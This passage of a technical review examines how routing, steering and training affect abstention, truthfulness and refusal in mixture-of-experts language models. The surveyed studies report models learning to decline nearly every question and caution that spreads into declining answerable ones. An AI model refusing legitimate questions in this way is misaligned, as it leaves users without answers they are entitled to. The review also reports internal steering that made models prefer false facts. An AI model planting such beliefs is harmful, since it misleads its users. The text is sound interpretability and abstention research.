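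The rankings allow a less dramatic explanation. The router's choice was among the top ten routes 37% of the time, more than the 30% expected by chance. Yoon and colleagues made the alternatives by adding random noise to the router's scores, which probably produced a wider range of good and bad results. If so, an average route would rarely be the best of the 33, even though it was not a poor choice.

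Their router-only update tests whether training can find the better routes. At each hard token, they sampled alternative routes, took the one that best predicted the next token of a correct solution, and trained the last layer's router to prefer it. The share of uncertain tokens fell from 9.8% to 8.2% when the updated model wrote its own solutions. At the remaining uncertain tokens, the router still chose the best route only 2.4% of the time, and the gap between its choice and the best route was no smaller. The slight gains in mathematics therefore came without the router learning to find the best route.

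Missing facts pose a further difficulty, because picking the best route required knowing the right token in advance. One route may make the right date more likely while another makes a wrong date more likely, and the model can't tell which to trust. But a researcher could still measure how much the routes disagree without knowing the answer, by running several of them at the point where the answer begins and comparing their predictions. If predictions varied more on questions the model can't answer, and did so equally in medicine and law, this would be a sign of ignorance that holds across subjects.

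### A signal that the model does not use

The router computes its scores as P·h, where P is its matrix and h is the vector it receives from the stream. A linear classifier that applies weights w to these scores computes w·(P·h), which equals (Pᵀw)·h, so a linear classifier with weights Pᵀw could get the same result directly from the stream. Detecting ignorance from router scores is therefore never evidence that the information exists only in the router. It partly supports the shared-disposition view, which needs such a signal in the stream.

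The model may still act on the signal through routing, for example by sending doubtful tokens to an expert that favours "I don't know". Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, tested a similar possibility for errors in reasoning. They gave nine sparse models a partial solution to a problem and asked whether its last step was correct. In the eight models for which they trained classifiers, the router's scores separated correct from wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88.

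Du and colleagues then replaced the router's scores with scores recorded on a solution to a different problem, leaving the text unchanged. If the models used the routing signal, scores from a wrong step should have pushed them towards the verdict "incorrect" more than scores from a correct step did. Replacing the scores in every layer changed the verdicts more than random changes of the same size did. But in only one of the nine models, gpt-oss-20b, the direction of the change depended on whether the source step was correct. When they instead replaced the residual stream at a single layer, the direction depended on correctness in eight of the nine models, although in OLMoE much of this effect came from the wording of the steps.

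The experiment is the best available evidence on this point, and it suggests that a model's judgement of correctness depends mainly on the residual stream. But it tested mistakes in mathematics, and a missing fact may leave different traces. The same replacement could test abstention training. A researcher could take the router's scores from a medical question that the fine-tuned model declines and insert them while the model reads a legal question it can answer. If the model then declined the legal question, but still answered it when given scores from an answerable medical question, abstention would depend on the routes.

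A signal in the residual stream that a question is unanswerable doesn't guarantee that the model will abstain, either. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied mathematics and programming questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°. In eleven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the internal vectors separated these questions from answerable ones before the model had written a word, with an average AUROC of 0.94. The models often answered anyway, in one case giving the cotangent as 0.

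This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.09 with the direction for safety refusal, far below the 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues found between refusals of unanswerable and harmful prompts. Part of the gap arises because Du and Hu first removed what answerable questions have in common. Without that step, the average similarity was 0.24. The questions also differ, since an impossible calculation breaks a rule, while most of Son and colleagues' unanswerable prompts concerned things that don't exist.

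Adding the direction to the internal vectors as the model wrote made it more likely to point out that a question was invalid, and subtracting it made this less likely. In the clearest cases, the change was 33 to 52 percentage points larger than with a random direction. The signal could therefore change the models' answers when it was strong enough, but ordinary training had left the link between the two too weak, and abstention training would have to strengthen it.

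## Whether truthfulness and refusal depend on the route

If a model's truthfulness and refusals depend on its route, it should use different experts when it refuses a request than when it complies. It should also be hard to make the model more truthful without changing which experts it uses. Researchers have tested both predictions on released sparse models without retraining them. Changing which experts a model uses can change its behaviour, but so can editing its internal vectors while the routes stay almost the same.

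### Routing when only the behaviour changes

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, gave three sparse models harmful requests, each paired with a prewritten refusal and a prewritten compliant response. Each model processed both responses as if it had written them, and the researchers recorded the routing of the response tokens. As a control, they compared the routing for refusals of different requests.

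They measured similarity in two ways. The first takes the eight experts with the most routing weight in each layer and counts how many the two responses share. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the weights of all the experts:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p_i · log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i · log₂(q_i / m_i), summed over all experts i

Here p_i and q_i are the two weights for expert i, and m_i is their average. The divergence is 0 if the weights are identical and 1 if no expert has weight in both sets. One reported value is above 0.69, the maximum with natural logarithms, so the paper probably uses base 2. The toy layer has gates of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Changing the first two to 0.44 each gives a divergence of 0.035 from the original, and swapping the original 0.64 and 0.24 gives 0.14.

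| Model | Shared experts: refusal and compliance, same request | Shared experts: refusals of different requests | Divergence: same request | Divergence: different requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 of 8 | 5.34 of 8 | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 of 8 | 6.71 of 8 | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 of 8 | 5.79 of 8 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

On both measures, the routing changed less when the response switched from refusal to compliance than when the request changed. A model can therefore write very different responses with nearly the same experts.

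A few experts could still matter despite these averages. In Qwen3, an overlap of 7.18 means that an average of about 0.8 experts out of the top eight differ in each layer, or roughly 39 across its 48 layers. Changing the request replaces about 62, which is not a dramatic difference. The result is also surprising, because refusals of different requests tend to share wording, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", while a refusal and a compliant answer share little. If early layers route mostly by token, as other studies found, the refusals should have had more experts in common than they did.

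In a second comparison, Zhang and colleagues put a fixed prefix, designed to make the model refuse, in front of harmless coding and translation tasks. They compared the routing of each task's own words with and without the prefix. The divergence was 0.0346 for one task and 0.0098 for the other (the paper's text and table assign these values to opposite tasks). The divergence between coding and translation was larger, at 0.41 without the prefix and 0.34 with it.

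This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the small figures come from comparing the same words with and without a prefix, while the large ones come from comparing different words. Any router that responds to individual tokens would produce this pattern. The translation tasks were also between English and Cherokee, and those tasks probably have less in common with Python code than medicine has with law.

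A third comparison partly avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones, keeping the topic and sentence structure as close as they could. Routing diverged by 0.10 between the two versions, compared with 0.23 to 0.24 between randomly paired requests of the same kind. Changing the intent therefore shifted routing a little under half as much as switching to a different request, though the changed words must account for some of that shift.

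None of these experiments tests spontaneous abstention, in which a model meets a question it can't answer and "I don't know" becomes its most likely reply. With ready-made responses, the researchers decide whether the model refuses, and with a fixed prefix, they push it to refuse. The prefix comparison also covers routing only on the words of the request, not at the position where the answer begins. A closer test would record routing at that position on questions the model declines, and on equally hard questions from the same subject that it answers wrongly.

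### Raising truthfulness with the routes held nearly fixed

Zhang and colleagues made these comparisons to support a method of steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal vectors as it runs. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged, but in a sparse model the added vector also reaches the router and may send tokens to different experts. Their method, RARE (router-agnostic representation engineering), is meant to prevent this. For truthfulness, it works as follows:

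1. Take 200 questions from TruthfulQA, pair each with its best answer and with one incorrect answer, and record the vectors that the routers receive as the model processes each answer.
2. Choose the layers where the truthful and untruthful vectors differ most, and compute a direction u in each that leads from untruthful to truthful.
3. Remove the part of u that would change the router's scores.
4. Add what remains to the internal vectors during the first five steps of the response.

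The third step is possible because the router's scores are P·h, a linear function of its input. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors covering every direction that P responds to, then:

u′ = u − Q·Qᵀ·u, and therefore P·(h + u′) = P·h

Suppose an internal vector has three numbers and the router uses only the first two. Removing the part the router uses from the direction (0.3, −0.2, 0.9) leaves (0, 0, 0.9). Adding this to the vector changes what the experts receive but not which experts run. A router with 128 experts responds to at most 128 independent directions in a vector that may be thousands of numbers long, so most independent directions remain available for such changes.

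An edit in one layer also changes the inputs to later routers. RARE therefore runs the unedited model first, stores its router inputs, and uses them to correct the routing in selected layers (37 of the 48 in Qwen3). Zhang and colleagues checked the routing on Mixtral while steering a different behaviour. In the last 16 layers, the cosine distance between the edited and unedited models' router scores was 0.04 to 0.12 without the projection and correction. Adding them reduced the distance to below 0.00001 in most of those layers and to at most 0.004 in the others. The routes are therefore very close to the originals, but not necessarily identical.

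The test used 200 other TruthfulQA questions and a multiple-choice score called MC1. This is the share of questions on which the model gives the truthful answer a higher probability than any of the listed false ones. The mean over six sparse models rose from 41.0% to 58.6%, with gains of 12.5 to 23.5 points in individual models. The best direction combined the difference between the average truthful and average untruthful vectors with an adjustment for how the vectors in each group vary. The difference alone raised the mean only to 46.5%.

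Truthfulness, at least on this test, can improve greatly while the routes hardly change. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need to select different experts to favour truthful answers. The selected experts may still produce much of the effect, because they process the edited vectors.

The evidence comes from a single dataset, TruthfulQA, which was used both to derive the steering direction and to test it. Truthful answers in TruthfulQA often deny a popular belief, so the direction may partly represent a preference for denials. The model only ranks listed answers, so the score doesn't measure whether it would abstain when writing its own. Zhang and colleagues compared steering with and without the routing protection only for another behaviour, so it is unknown how much the protection contributes to truthfulness.

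They also didn't break the results down by subject. TruthfulQA's categories include health and law, so a researcher could compute the direction from health questions alone and test it on legal ones. If it worked as well on legal questions as on new health questions, the two subjects would share a direction for truthfulness that doesn't depend on rerouting.

### Rerouting and steering on the same benchmark

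Counterfactual Routing, which gives extra weight to supposedly dormant experts, allows a rough comparison because Hu and colleagues also measured MC1. Three of the models in the two studies are the same or closely related.

| Model | Gain from changing the experts | Gain from RARE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.0 points | 15.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1.7 points | 20.0 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.3 points | 14.0 points |

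This comparison is unfair because RARE learned its direction from TruthfulQA answers, while Hu and colleagues ranked experts by their effect on ordinary web text. The starting scores also differ (34% and 47% for Qwen3, for example), so the studies probably used different model versions or test formats.

The comparison does weaken one of Hu and colleagues' arguments. They tested two older methods designed for dense models, one that shifts internal vectors towards truthful answers and one that adjusts output probabilities. Neither raised MC1 by as much as one point on any of the three models. Hu and colleagues concluded that such methods fail because they act after the router has chosen experts that lack the necessary knowledge. RARE keeps the router's choices and still gains 14 to 20 points, so the choice of experts can't be the main obstacle on this benchmark.

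Hu and colleagues also had the models use random experts. MC1 fell by 2.5 to 3.7 points, while scores in the four subject groups of MMLU fell by 4.6 to 8.9. Truthfulness was therefore not unusually sensitive to routing, although MC1 started lower and so had less room to fall.

### Changing the experts to make answers more faithful

The strongest evidence on the other side concerns faithfulness, which means keeping to a supplied document. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, present SteerMoE, a method that changes which experts a model uses and leaves its parameters alone. They gave six sparse models questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, both with and without the passage containing the answer. For each expert, they then calculated:

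difference = (share of question tokens using the expert with the passage) − (share using it without the passage)

Experts with a large positive difference are associated with relying on the document, and those with a large negative difference with relying on memory. For every token during inference, SteerMoE raises the scores of chosen experts with positive differences just above the highest score in the layer, and lowers the scores of chosen experts with negative differences just below the lowest. In one example, a document stated that Google developed the iPod. Qwen3 answered "Apple" before steering and "Google" afterwards.

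The table gives the percentage of faithful answers before and after steering. MQuAKE contains altered facts like the one about the iPod. In the unanswerable set, the sentence with the answer is missing, and the prompt includes an instruction to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. MCTest is a control with ordinary reading questions.

| Model | Experts changed | MQuAKE | Unanswerable | MCTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
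| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 500 of 6,144 | 81 → 97 | 47 → 59 | 95 → 95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 105 of 4,608 | 83 → 97 | 37 → 43 | 95 → 98 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 60 of 768 | 75 → 91 | 28 → 24 | 96 → 92 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 50 of 1,024 | 97 → 94 | 26 → 38 | 84 → 83 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 85 of 512 | 39 → 60 | 29 → 39 | 98 → 95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 110 of 256 | 47 → 74 | 49 → 28 | 95 → 88 |

The paper's headline gain of 27% is Mixtral's 27-point rise on MQuAKE, which Fayyaz and colleagues achieved with a broad intervention that changed 43% of the model's experts. They don't report the effect of changing the same number of random experts, so some of the gain could come from disrupting the model's recall of facts in general. If the model can't recall "Apple", it is more likely to give the document's answer, "Google".

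The unanswerable set is the closest of these tests to abstention, and its results are much weaker. Scores rose by 6 to 12 points in four models but fell by 4 in gpt-oss-20b and by 21 in Mixtral, for an average gain of 2.5 points, compared with 15 on MQuAKE. In Mixtral, the same setting made the model repeat a document's claims much more often and abstain much less often when the document lacked the answer. The experts that SteerMoE finds therefore seem to affect how much a model relies on a document rather than its general tendency to abstain.

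Faithfulness to a document can also conflict with honesty. If the document says Google developed the iPod, a model that represents Apple as the developer but answers "Google" is faithful to the document. But if the user wants to know who really developed the iPod, the model is asserting something it represents as false.

### Why a lever need not be a location

The results of RARE and SteerMoE are compatible, although they seem to disagree about whether behaviour depends on routing. SteerMoE shows that changing the choice of experts changes faithfulness, and RARE shows that changing the internal vectors changes truthfulness. Neither method establishes where training stored these dispositions, because changing one part of a model can change a behaviour even if the disposition is stored elsewhere.

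The toy model of transfer shows how selecting a particular expert can make a model abstain even though the disposition to abstain is in the shared part. Suppose the model abstains when its score reaches 1, and that abstention training changed only the shared part, which now contributes 0.8 on a certain question. The two selected experts add nothing, so the model answers. Another expert, which the training did not change, would add 0.3 because it happens to make cautious wording more likely. If a researcher forces the router to select it, the score rises to 1.1 and the model abstains.

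A disposition such as truthfulness or refusal could also be located in the experts without depending on the route. If training had raised every expert's contribution to it by the same amount, swapping one expert for another would change nothing. A researcher who tested only different routes would wrongly conclude that the experts played no part.

RARE's success with truthfulness doesn't show that truthfulness is stored outside the experts. Zhang and colleagues also used RARE to make models prefer a false fact to a true one, and the share of 200 test facts for which the models did so rose from 16.8% to 96.3%. Yet some facts depend on particular experts. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn switched off a few experts for each question, and the models then got many questions wrong that they had previously answered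 correctly. Editing the internal vectors can evidently override what the experts contribute. RARE's factual edits also made the models less accurate on closely related facts that should have stayed the same, with the share of correct preferences falling from 85.0% to 22.9%.

How often a model uses an expert is also a poor guide to where a behavior is stored. Salomone and colleagues removed the 16 experts that Command A+ used disproportionately for code. The model became much worse at predicting the text of programming problems but solved as many of 60 test problems as before, though a test this small could have missed a slight loss. The experts clearly helped the model process text about code, but they weren't obviously necessary for writing code. Similarly, the experts that SteerMoE detects may respond to the presence of a document without storing the habit of trusting it.

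In their verdict experiments, Du and colleagues also distinguished which experts run from what those experts produce. Replacing the router scores in all layers changed between 6% and 23% of verdicts, compared with 3% to 11% for random changes of the same size. The routes therefore affected the verdict, but usually in a way that did not track correctness.

Du and colleagues also replaced the experts' combined output at one layer, and in five of the nine models the change in the verdict depended on whether the source step was correct. The experts' output can therefore carry information about correctness even when the choice of experts does not. In Qwen3, the effect was about 8% as large as that of replacing the whole residual stream at that point, which also includes the output of attention and earlier layers. If abstention works similarly, keeping the routes fixed would leave much of the experts'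 influence in place.

### Components behind the decision to abstain

The most direct interventions on abstention come from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, apparently all dense. Just before the model writes its first word, they calculate:

margin = highest score of any token that starts an answer − highest score of any token that starts an abstention

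The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer (positive) or abstain (negative) in 97.6% of cases.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every feed-forward part and every attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them all. The circuit consisted of the components whose gates resisted the pressure, a median of 5.2% of all components.

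Feed-forward parts, which would consist of experts in a sparse model, were heavily over-represented in the circuit. They made up 25% of its components on average, but in a model with 32 attention heads per layer they are only about 3% of all components (one in 33). The rest of the circuit was attention heads, which every token would also use in a sparse model. This majority is weaker evidence for the shared-disposition view than it seems, because heads greatly outnumber feed-forward parts in the whole model.

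The components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32% to 42%. Amplification mostly made the models more cautious overall, without helping them tell the two kinds of question apart.

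Reading the components worked better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on three question sets to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should abstain. Without further training, it beat the models' own decisions on two new sets by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The signals therefore carried over between datasets, although the researchers didn't test transfer between subjects.

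The work also extends to two larger models. One, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, is probably sparse, and accuracy on one of the new question sets rose from 62.0% to 77.3%. The method treats each layer's feed-forward part as a single component, so it can't show whether particular experts matter.

A researcher could divide that component by giving each expert its own gate, then find the circuit separately for medical and legal questions in a sparse model trained to abstain on medicine. If the same attention heads and experts appeared in both circuits, the model would be using the same parts to abstain on both subjects, even if some of those parts were experts. If the legal circuit lacked the experts that mattered in medicine and the model abstained less in law, that would be the first direct support for the route-bound view. The researcher would still have to restore those experts to their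 values from before the abstention training to confirm that training had stored the behavior in them.

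## Training a model to admit ignorance in one subject and testing it in another

A direct test of the two views would be to train a sparse model to abstain in one subject and then count how often it abstains in another. No published study appears to have done this. In similar experiments on dense models, abstention carried over well in some cases and hardly at all in others, so transfer can fail even without routing.

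### Training on examples of "I don't know"

Much abstention training builds on R-Tuning, an early method that An, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe and use as a baseline in *Purging the Gray Zone*. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model a large set of questions with known answers.
2. Sort the questions by whether the model answered correctly.
3. Keep the correct answer as the target for questions it got right, and make "I don't know" the target for those it got wrong.
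4. Fine-tune the model on both groups.

The loss for one example is the usual one for imitating a text:

loss = −Σ log p(target token | the question and the earlier target tokens), summed over the target's tokens

The sorting has to be repeated for each model, because a question that one model can answer may be beyond another.

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 medical questions correctly, and fine-tuning then trains it to answer those 600 and decline the other 400. The model can lower its loss by using any feature that separates the two groups. A general signal of unfamiliarity would work, and would also be useful for legal questions. But if most of the 400 questions concern rare diseases, the model could instead learn to decline whenever a question names a rare disease, which would not help with a question about land registration. Dense and sparse models can both learn either rule.

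The sorting also makes mistakes. A model may guess correctly by luck, or know the answer and lose the mark because of its format. A stricter version of R-Tuning samples ten answers to each question and keeps the question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong. An and colleagues propose a different filter, GeoDe, which trains a linear classifier to predict from the model's final-layer vector x whether its answer will be correct. If the classifier has weights w and offset b, the distance of a question from the boundary between the two groups is:

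distance = |w·x + b| / |w|

GeoDe keeps the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary and labels each by the side it falls on, so the classifier's prediction replaces the model's actual score. This ties the training examples to a signal already in the residual stream, as the shared-disposition view proposes.

### Training with rewards

Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers instead, so a developer can encourage abstention by penalising wrong ones. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A model that is right with probability p then expects to earn p − λ(1 − p) by answering, so it should answer only if:

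p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% for λ = 1 and about 91% for λ = 10. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that, as expected, a larger penalty on logic puzzles led to more abstentions, somewhat fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. The rule is the same for every subject, but the model has to estimate p, and it practises this only on the training questions.

Two other studies use quite different rewards. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained models on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. One question asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, when she had already divorced. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a model to abstain and then explain what information is missing. Both studies also give points for correct formatting, which the table leaves out.

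| Question and response | TimeQA reward | Abstain-R1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Has an answer; the model gets it right | 2 | 1 |
| Has an answer; the model gets it wrong | 0, or partial credit for shared words | 0 |
| Has an answer; the model abstains | 0 | −1 |
| Has no answer; the model answers anyway | 0 | 0 |
| Has no answer; the model abstains | 1 | 1 with a correct explanation, otherwise 0.3 |

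When a question has an answer, neither reward scores abstaining above a wrong answer. Under the Abstain-R1 reward, a model that has no idea of the answer should still guess unless it is more than 50% sure that none exists. Both rewards therefore teach a model to recognise defective questions, and the second discourages it from admitting that it doesn't know the answer.

The proportion of unanswerable questions also matters. Only 12.4% of the questions in the easier half of TimeQA have no answer. When Zhou and colleagues raised this to 50%, the model learned to decline every question. This is unsurprising given their reward, because a model that always declines would earn an average of 0.5. A model that always answers would earn more only if it averaged more than 1 of the 2 available points on answerable questions.

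Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small dense model, and its abstention on unanswerable questions became competitive with that of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger sparse model without this training. The model first learned from 4,600 written examples that included medical reasoning, life sciences, ethics and world knowledge, and then underwent reinforcement learning on mathematics problems only. The tests covered many subjects, and one of them drew on the same sources as the written examples. The improvement outside mathematics may therefore come from the first stage rather than from transfer of the mathematics training.

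### From trivia to science questions

An and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They trained two dense models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, then tested them on Natural Questions (questions from search-engine users), SciQ (science exam questions) and SimpleQA (obscure questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4). All four sets ask for short written answers, so the format changes little between training and testing.

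The table compares R-Tuning and GeoDe with instructing the original model to abstain when unsure. The abstention score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the percentage of questions the original model got wrong that the new model declines, and the percentage of the new model's abstentions that fall on such questions. The answering score does the same for correct answers. The GeoDe figures are for the version that reads the model's vector just before it answers.

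| Model and test set | Abstention score: instruction / R-Tuning / GeoDe | Answering score: instruction / R-Tuning / GeoDe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 35.3 / 71.6 / 73.7 | 78.7 / 77.3 / 80.9 |
| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 56.3 / 78.1 / 78.4 | 61.4 / 47.0 / 54.0 |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 5.6 / 58.2 / 58.5 | 83.3 / 69.9 / 81.9 |
| Llama3-8B, SimpleQA | 64.0 / 96.1 / 94.8 | 14.6 / 14.6 / 18.4 |
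| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 55.1 / 74.3 / 77.4 | 74.0 / 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 65.4 / 70.5 / 71.3 | 55.1 / 50.3 / 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, SciQ | 44.5 / 45.1 / 47.2 | 81.8 / 86.5 / 81.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 58.6 / 63.6 / 67.3 | 11.7 / 12.6 / 13.0 |

Llama's result on SciQ is the best evidence that abstention can transfer. With only an instruction to abstain, the model almost never abstained correctly on science questions. After R-Tuning on trivia, its abstention score was 58, though it also gave fewer correct answers. GeoDe reached the same abstention score and lost hardly any correct answers, which suggests that much of the loss under R-Tuning came from badly sorted training examples rather than the change of subject.

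Qwen3-8B had the same training and barely improved on science. Its abstention score rose by 19 points on trivia but only 0.6 on SciQ. It started from a much higher score there but finished 13 points below Llama, so it had room to improve.

The SimpleQA scores are harder to interpret, because a model that can answer only 5% of a set of questions gets an abstention score of 97 by declining all of them. Llama's 96.1 could therefore come from a model that has only learned to decline anything obscure.

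TriviaQA also covers many subjects, including science, so Llama may have learned to abstain on science from the science questions in its training set. A stricter test would remove those questions before training. An and colleagues didn't test medicine or law separately.

### From dated facts to other tasks

Zhou and colleagues report worse transfer. They fine-tuned the dense models Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the easier half of TimeQA, each accompanied by a passage of text. They also trained the smaller model to imitate worked reasoning and then trained it with reinforcement learning. They tested the models on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage; MMLU, which covers academic subjects; and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. In each cell of the table, the first number is for correct abstentions and the second is for abstentions on questions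 that had an answer.

| Model and training | SQuAD (1,531 unanswerable) | MMLU (240 unanswerable) | HellaSwag (240 unanswerable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 193 / 19 | 17 / 60 | 7 / 44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on examples | 1,062 / 330 | 42 / 92 | 33 / 134 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 1,266 / 1,047 | 18 / 103 | 36 / 267 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on examples | 1,052 / 665 | 28 / 133 | 43 / 161 |
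| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 / 4 | 8 / 1 | 5 / 1 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to generalise to new domains. This is fair for MMLU and HellaSwag, where even the fine-tuned 7B model failed to abstain on more than four fifths of the unanswerable questions, and most of its abstentions were mistakes. It seems too pessimistic for SQuAD, where the 7B model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 13% to 69%, and three quarters of its abstentions were correct.

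Question format explains this pattern at least as well as subject does. SQuAD questions, like the training questions, come with a passage, and the model can abstain by noticing that the passage lacks the answer. MMLU and HellaSwag questions come with a list of options instead. The 7B model is dense, so its poor MMLU result can't be due to medical or legal experts that the training never reached, but a researcher might have blamed such experts if the model had been sparse.

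Reinforcement learning had a larger effect, cutting the 1.5B model's abstentions on SQuAD from 2,313, many of them wrong, to 15. On the training task, the easier TimeQA questions, it produced more correct abstentions than fine-tuning on examples did, but it made the model more likely to answer on the other tasks. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar effect after reasoning training, also in dense models. A model can thus learn to abstain on its training task while becoming less likely to abstain on others, so a test of transfer should include the model's scores from before training.

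### Which training examples teach abstention

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, traced abstention to individual examples in general instruction data. They started with 300 questions that a model should decline, mostly because nobody knows the answer or because the question rests on a false premise. For each training example z, they then estimated how much giving it more weight would change f, the average log-probability of the abstaining responses:

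influence of z = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇loss(z)

The gradients ∇f and ∇loss(z) measure how f and the example's loss change with each parameter, and H describes the curvature of the training loss around the current parameters. An example has a large positive influence if learning it moves the parameters in a direction that makes abstention more likely. In one such example, the prompt asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explained that she is fictional.

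Luo and colleagues changed 2.5% of the training examples, chosen from the top or bottom of this ranking, and retrained four small dense models: OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-7B, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3.5-2B. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing the responses in them with abstentions clearly increased abstention. Abstention rose most on the two kinds of question used to choose the examples, and much less on questions that depend on personal views or lack a necessary detail.

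Rewriting randomly chosen examples produced relatively broader gains on other kinds of question. How far abstention spreads therefore depends partly on which prompts a developer uses to train it. A developer who picks only the most effective medical examples could get strong abstention in medicine and less elsewhere, even in a model without experts.

Influence scores could also help show where a sparse model stores abstention. The formula adds up contributions from all the parameters, and Luo and colleagues' approximation of H treats each weight matrix separately. A researcher could therefore calculate how much medical examples influence legal abstention through attention and through each expert. The researcher would then have to confirm the result by retraining, because influence scores predicted the effects of reweighting poorly in the dense models.

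A developer can also tie refusal to a topic on purpose. In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) made models refuse harmless topics such as rivers, then asked about subtopics such as the Nile. The refusal rate was 19% lower on subtopics on average, but only 7% lower after fine-tuning on examples. The smaller drop is unsurprising because the fine-tuning examples included questions about subtopics. The models included Llama 3.1, which is dense, and GPT-4o, whose architecture OpenAI has not disclosed. Refusing by topic requires no check on what the model knows, so it isn't abstention, but the results show that refusal can follow a topic's boundaries when the training examples mark them.

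### Whether one mechanism serves every subject

If a model decides whether to abstain in the same way in every subject, training on one subject could improve that decision in all of them. The closest evidence is the circuit of attention heads and feed-forward parts that Nguyen and colleagues found in ten dense models. They identified it using questions from three benchmarks: KUQ, whose questions have no known answer; SQuAD 2.0, where the passage may lack the answer; and MuSiQue, where one of several necessary documents may be missing. On new questions from these benchmarks, the circuit's contributions alone indicated the whole model's decision 88% of the time.

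This suggests a common mechanism but doesn't establish one. Nguyen and colleagues used the three benchmarks together to find a single circuit for each model. If KUQ and MuSiQue relied on different components, the method could have put both sets of components into one circuit. The benchmarks also differ in why a question has no answer, not in subject.

Even a common mechanism needn't produce equal abstention. In Llama 3.1 8B, the balance between answering and abstaining was very different on the three benchmarks:

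| Benchmark | Answerable questions the model would decline | Unanswerable questions it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 29% | 35% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 34% | 26% |
| MuSiQue | 74% | 2% |

If training made this model more cautious on KUQ and all of the added caution transferred to MuSiQue, the model could decline to answer almost every question there, which would make its abstention useless.

Nguyen and colleagues also removed parts of the circuit and measured how well the model's preference for answering still separated answerable from unanswerable questions. Removing the components that favour abstaining lowered the AUROC by only 0.03. Removing those that favour answering lowered it by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for random components. The separation therefore seems to depend mostly on how strongly the model is pushed to answer, and less on a separate signal that knowledge is missing.

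That is a point in favour of the route-bound view, because a feed-forward part can push the model to answer. One question in KUQ asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The benchmark labels it unanswerable, which is debatable, and Llama 3.2 3B answered "Yes". The model's output scores favoured answering by 7.9, and a single feed-forward part contributed 8.3. In a sparse model, such a contribution would come from the experts selected in that layer. If abstention training worked by weakening that contribution in the medical experts, unchanged legal experts could still push the model to answer.

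*You Only Pass Once* (2026), by contrast, offers some evidence that a signal of unanswerability can carry over between datasets. It reports a small classifier with a "cannot answer" option, trained on the internal vectors of a 7-billion-parameter model (probably dense) whose own parameters stayed fixed. After training on αNLI, which asks for the most likely explanation of an event, the classifier caught 85% of the unanswerable questions in HellaSwag, though the two datasets are fairly similar because both test common sense. When the classifier was trained on MuSiQue instead, its overall accuracy on HellaSwag was 68%, slightly below the 70% that the model achieved when simply offered "cannot answer" as an option. Training on one dataset therefore doesn't always improve on what the model could already do on another.

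### Emergent misalignment

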